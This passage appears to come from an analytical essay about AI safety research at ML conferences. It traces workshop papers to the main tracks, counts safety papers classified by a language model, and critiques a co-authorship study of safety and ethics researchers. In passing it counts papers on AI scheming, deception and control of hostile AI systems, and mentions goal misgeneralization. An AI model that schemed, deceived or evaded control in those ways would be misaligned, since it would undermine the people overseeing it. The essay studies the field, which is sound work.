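A small sample shows what such a study would have to deal with. It consists of the five alignment papers from Safe Machine Learning in 2019, two award winners from the 2022 ML Safety Workshop, and the five prize-winning papers from the 2024 mechanistic interpretability workshop. A dash means that the paper's later history is unconfirmed, so the authors may have continued the work.

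| Workshop | Paper | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Machine Learning, 2019 | Krueger and colleagues, hidden incentives | longer draft with a new title, 2020 |
| | Carey, quantilization | – |
| | Kosoy, learning with an adviser | – |
| | Kenton and colleagues, avoiding catastrophes | – |
| | Clark and Hadfield, regulatory markets | new draft with a new title, 2023 |
| ML Safety Workshop, 2022 | Griffin and colleagues, side effects | – |
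| | Perez and Ribeiro, attacks on GPT-3 | – |
| Mechanistic Interpretability, 2024 | Park and colleagues, geometry of categories | ICLR 2025 |
| | *InversionView*, reading a network's activity | NeurIPS 2024 |
| | Shi and colleagues, tests for circuits | NeurIPS 2024 |
| | Mueller, missed causes | – |
| | Karvonen and colleagues, sparse autoencoders on board games | NeurIPS 2024 |

The records for the first seven papers mostly stop at the workshop. Krakovna published the report on the 2019 meeting six weeks later. It describes Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal that governments make AI developers buy regulation from private companies, which would compete for customers under government supervision. Hadfield and Clark returned to the idea four years later in "Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance", which a search for the exact 2019 title would miss.

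"Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning", the paper about the agent that ran past the coin, also started at a workshop, Uncertainty and Robustness in 2021. A year later it was in the ICML main track as "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning", with the first two authors in the opposite order. Workshops are supposed to encourage this move to a main conference.

The 2024 winners have by far the best record, with at least four of the five reaching a main track within a year. But the workshop had little to do with three of those acceptances. Papers for NeurIPS 2024 were due on 22 May, a week before the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's deadline, so these three were already under submission to the main conference when they were sent to the workshop. Comments in Vienna may have improved the final versions.

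The sample favours successful papers. Judges chose the prizewinners for their quality, and the other 88 papers accepted in 2024 may have done much worse. The two award winners from 2022 are easy to identify because institutions with an interest in them advertised the awards. The University of Oxford advertised one, and the company AE Studio, which hosts a page about Perez and Ribeiro's paper, advertised the other. The 2019 papers have had longer to find a venue but came out when far fewer reviewers knew the subject.

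Even with a complete record, seven papers would also be too few to estimate the rate reliably. If three of the seven from 2019 and 2022 had reached a conference, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 10% to 82%.

### Papers that travel the other way

Some papers go from the main track to a workshop, and organizers disagree about whether to allow it. In 2024 the interpretability workshop took papers under review elsewhere but refused any that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. In August 2025 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop welcomed papers under review at NeurIPS, where it was due to meet. Its 2026 edition, at ICML, also welcomed papers accepted to that conference's main track.

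The 2025 Actionable Interpretability Workshop at ICML had a separate track for accepted main-conference papers and did not review them again. *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning*, a 2026 ICML workshop, accepted papers recently published outside machine learning, but not papers from ICML, NeurIPS, ICLR or similar venues. Philosophers could therefore present a journal article to an audience unlikely to read the journal, but machine learning researchers had to submit new work.

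NeurIPS is stricter. Under Zamzmi and colleagues' rules for 2026, work from the main conference should not appear in a workshop, even in an invited talk. The interpretability workshop was held at NeurIPS in 2025, but its 2026 policy would have broken these rules.

There is a good case for the looser policy. ICML accepted 6,552 papers this year, and few people can search that many posters for the dozen that matter to them. A workshop puts the relevant papers in one room, and it may also introduce the safety community to authors who wrote a relevant paper without knowing the community existed. But papers already accepted elsewhere take up poster space and talk slots that unfinished work needs more.

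The looser policy also makes the publication record harder to interpret. Suppose a workshop shows 100 papers, of which the main track has already accepted 20 and later accepts another 15. Anyone who matches titles without checking dates will report that 35% of the workshop's papers "went on" to the main track, when only 15% did.

### Safety papers in the main track

Counting safety papers in the main track avoids having to trace each one. In 2026 a team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers the team had collected from the three conferences since 2019. The model read each paper's title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class covered research on misaligned systems and on risks from the most advanced systems.

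| Year | Safety's share | On safety | All main-track papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, before NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Conference growth explains only a small part of the increase in safety papers. If safety had kept its 2019 share, ICLR and ICML would have had about 40 safety papers between them in 2026 instead of 999.

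*Position* (2026), a paper on whether researchers release their code, gives main-track figures for each conference, and their sum is within 2% of the table's total in every year from 2022 to 2025. This suggests that the team left out the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track, which had 460 papers in 2024. If so, the table omits tests such as AgentDojo, and safety's share of everything the conferences published may have been higher than the table shows.

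The labels are harder to check than the totals. The team revised the model's instructions until the labels seemed fair, then published the instructions and the explanation the model generated for each label. Anyone can look up a paper and disagree with its label, but the team's summary of the results gives no error rate.

The low numbers from early years suggest that the model rarely mislabels other papers as safety papers. Even if all nine papers from 2019 were mistakes, it would have mislabelled only one paper in 300. At that rate, it would have added fewer than 40 false safety papers in 2026. But it may make more mistakes with recent papers, because so many of them are about chatbots and use the vocabulary of safety. The early numbers also don't measure how many safety papers the model missed.

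Nine papers in 2019 still seems too few, given that the Safe Machine Learning workshop accepted 35 that May, 14 of them on adversarial examples. The numbers differ mostly because the workshop's organizers counted any defence against altered pixels as safety research, while most such papers would probably be classified under reliability by the 2026 team's model. Some still qualified as safety, and adversarial robustness was the largest safety subject in the main track from 2020 to 2022. Under the workshop's definition, the share of safety papers in the early years would be much higher and the growth less steep.

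Some of the growth may also come from researchers who are asking much the same question about a different system. Someone who attacked image classifiers in 2019 probably counted as a reliability researcher. If the same person now attacks chatbots, the team counts the work as safety because it is red-teaming.

Alignment papers provide a fairer comparison with the workshops. The Safe Machine Learning workshop accepted five in 2019, more than half the number of safety papers in all three main tracks that year. In 2024 the first mechanistic interpretability workshop accepted 93 papers, while the main tracks had 370 on all safety subjects. Workshops still accounted for a large part of the safety research at the conferences, but they were no longer the main place to find it.

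The number of papers varies widely by subject. Interpretability has the most over the whole period, with 657 of the 2,328 (28%), followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming (286) and safeguards (199). Only 34 papers are on scheming and deception, and nine are on control, which means limiting the damage that a hostile AI system could do. Researchers can do most of the work on the popular subjects with a public model and a standard test. They may publish a larger share of their work on the less popular subjects as reports and blog posts, which the count leaves out.

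### Who wrote them

The team also searched the safety papers' first pages and acknowledgements for names from a list of safety organizations, training programmes and funders. It found at least one in five of the nine papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text it could retrieve. The team estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

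This is the best available sign that safety research has spread through the wider field. The organized safety community publishes far more than it used to, but people with no visible connection to it now write most of the safety papers. The 56% figure is based on only nine papers, so the exact size of the fall from it means little.

"No visible connection" is also a loose category. It would include a professor who has spoken at five safety workshops, if neither the university nor the grant was on the team's list, and a student who took up the subject after a conversation at a social. The figures show that most authors work outside the listed organizations, but not how they became interested.

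Large companies lead a small number of the safety papers but contribute to more. Google DeepMind led 42, and its researchers contributed to 107 in all. OpenAI researchers contributed to 74 and Anthropic researchers to 51. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, about 5% of the total, while the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten. These links between companies and universities are one kind of mixing, though some of the company researchers may have come from the safety community.

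### The gap between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to study the gap between safety and ethics research. Their data contain only papers on those two subjects, so a paper on faster training that a safety researcher wrote with optimization specialists would not appear. The study therefore cannot show how separate safety researchers are from the rest of machine learning.

They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including the three large ones, FAccT, SaTML and several on language processing. The 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML were not yet available. They kept any paper that contained one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, this search found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but had false-alarm rates of 41%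 and 56%. They therefore had a language model check the remaining papers, which left 6,442. Two people reviewed 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with 91% and 94% of them.

Each paper's score is its number of safety terms divided by its total number of safety and ethics terms. A score of 1 counts as purely safety, 0 as purely ethics, and anything in between as mixed, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75 and counts as mixed. Each author's score is based on all their papers. Of the 4,564 people with at least two papers, 27% wrote only on safety, 22% only on ethics, and 51% had a mixed record.

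The main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one group. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the groups lowers both groups' rates but counts only once in the total. The three figures are consistent if, out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 are between two safety researchers, 36 between two ethics researchers and 17 between one of each.

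That calculation has no separate category for mixed authors, who make up half of the people in the network. Roytburg and Miller may have left them out or assigned each to the nearer side. Either choice would make the two groups look more separate, because people who work on both subjects are the most likely to connect them.

The two groups were certainly somewhat separate. Collaborations stayed within a group 83% of the time, compared with about 51% if the same collaborations had formed at random between two groups of these sizes. But the labels exaggerate this difference because they are based on the papers that the authors wrote together. Two people who wrote two papers together and none with anyone else automatically get the same label.

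Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few individuals, because the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains.

Their own comparison weakens that conclusion. When they kept the network but shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore has nothing to do with safety or ethics, because a few prolific people link almost everyone in a co-author network. Roytburg and Miller call the connection fragile because the top 1%'s share falls to zero after they remove the 100 best-connected authors, but it also falls to zero in both of their randomized networks.

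The headline also overstates the distance between the two fields. Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But such chains connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. At seven steps, the gap between the two fields is no longer statistically significant.

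Co-authorship is a strict test of contact, because people can read, cite and argue with each other for years without writing a paper together. The data also leave out workshops that do not publish proceedings. SoLaR's organizers set out to get safety researchers talking to specialists in fairness and ethics, but any success would show up in these numbers only if participants later wrote conference papers together.

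### What the workshops can take credit for

Safety's share of the main track nearly tripled between 2019 and 2022, and all of the 2022 papers were submitted before ChatGPT came out that November. The share rose most sharply in 2024, the first year in which every accepted paper was submitted after the release. Chatbots gave researchers a system to test, gave companies a reason to fund safety work, and made its importance obvious to reviewers.

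The 2019–2022 trend gives a rough idea of what might have happened without them. If it had continued, the share would have reached about 3.9% in 2026 instead of 8.3%. But this projection depends heavily on the count of nine papers from 2019. If the language model missed five others from that year, the projection falls to 2.2%. Workshops would not explain all of the earlier growth in any case, since new research agendas and grants appeared in the same years and language models were already improving.

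The effect of the ML Safety Workshop is the hardest to isolate. The workshop took place nine days after ChatGPT's release, so researchers who turned to safety in 2023 could have been responding to either or both. ChatGPT also increased the number of workshops, so even a close match between the growth of workshops and the growth of papers would be very weak evidence that the workshops led to the papers.

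Comparing safety with another subject might help separate the effect of workshops from that of chatbots. Safety's share grew about ninefold from 2022 to 2026. If the share of a subject that benefited equally from chatbots but had no workshops had grown sixfold, then workshops, together with anything else that set safety apart, would explain the remaining factor of 1.5. Such a subject is hard to find because popular subjects attract workshops, as agents did.

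A more convincing test would compare papers that barely got into a workshop with papers that barely missed. The two groups should be similar in quality, so if the accepted papers did better afterwards, the workshop probably helped. The effect could easily be too small to see at one event. If 40% of the accepted papers later reached a conference and 35% of the rejected ones did, a researcher would need roughly 1,500 papers in each group to detect the difference reliably. That would require scores for both groups from dozens of workshops, and organizers seldom publish the scores of rejected papers.

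Even this design would measure only a workshop's effect on a paper. CAIS suggested a control group of similar people who did not attend, which would also show whether attendees changed their research subject. But people who choose to attend a safety workshop may already be about to work on safety, and comparing publication records would not reveal that.

ICML's selection for 2026 offers a way around this problem. Neu and Paquette made the last cuts partly by taste, so the 26 or so rejected finalists should resemble many of the accepted ones. In 2029 someone could check whether the accepted subjects had gained more main-track papers, and more authors from outside the organizers' circles, than the rejected ones. The comparison would tend to understate a workshop's effect, however, because the rejected teams still had time to apply to NeurIPS and some of their subjects probably overlapped with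 workshops that ICML accepted.
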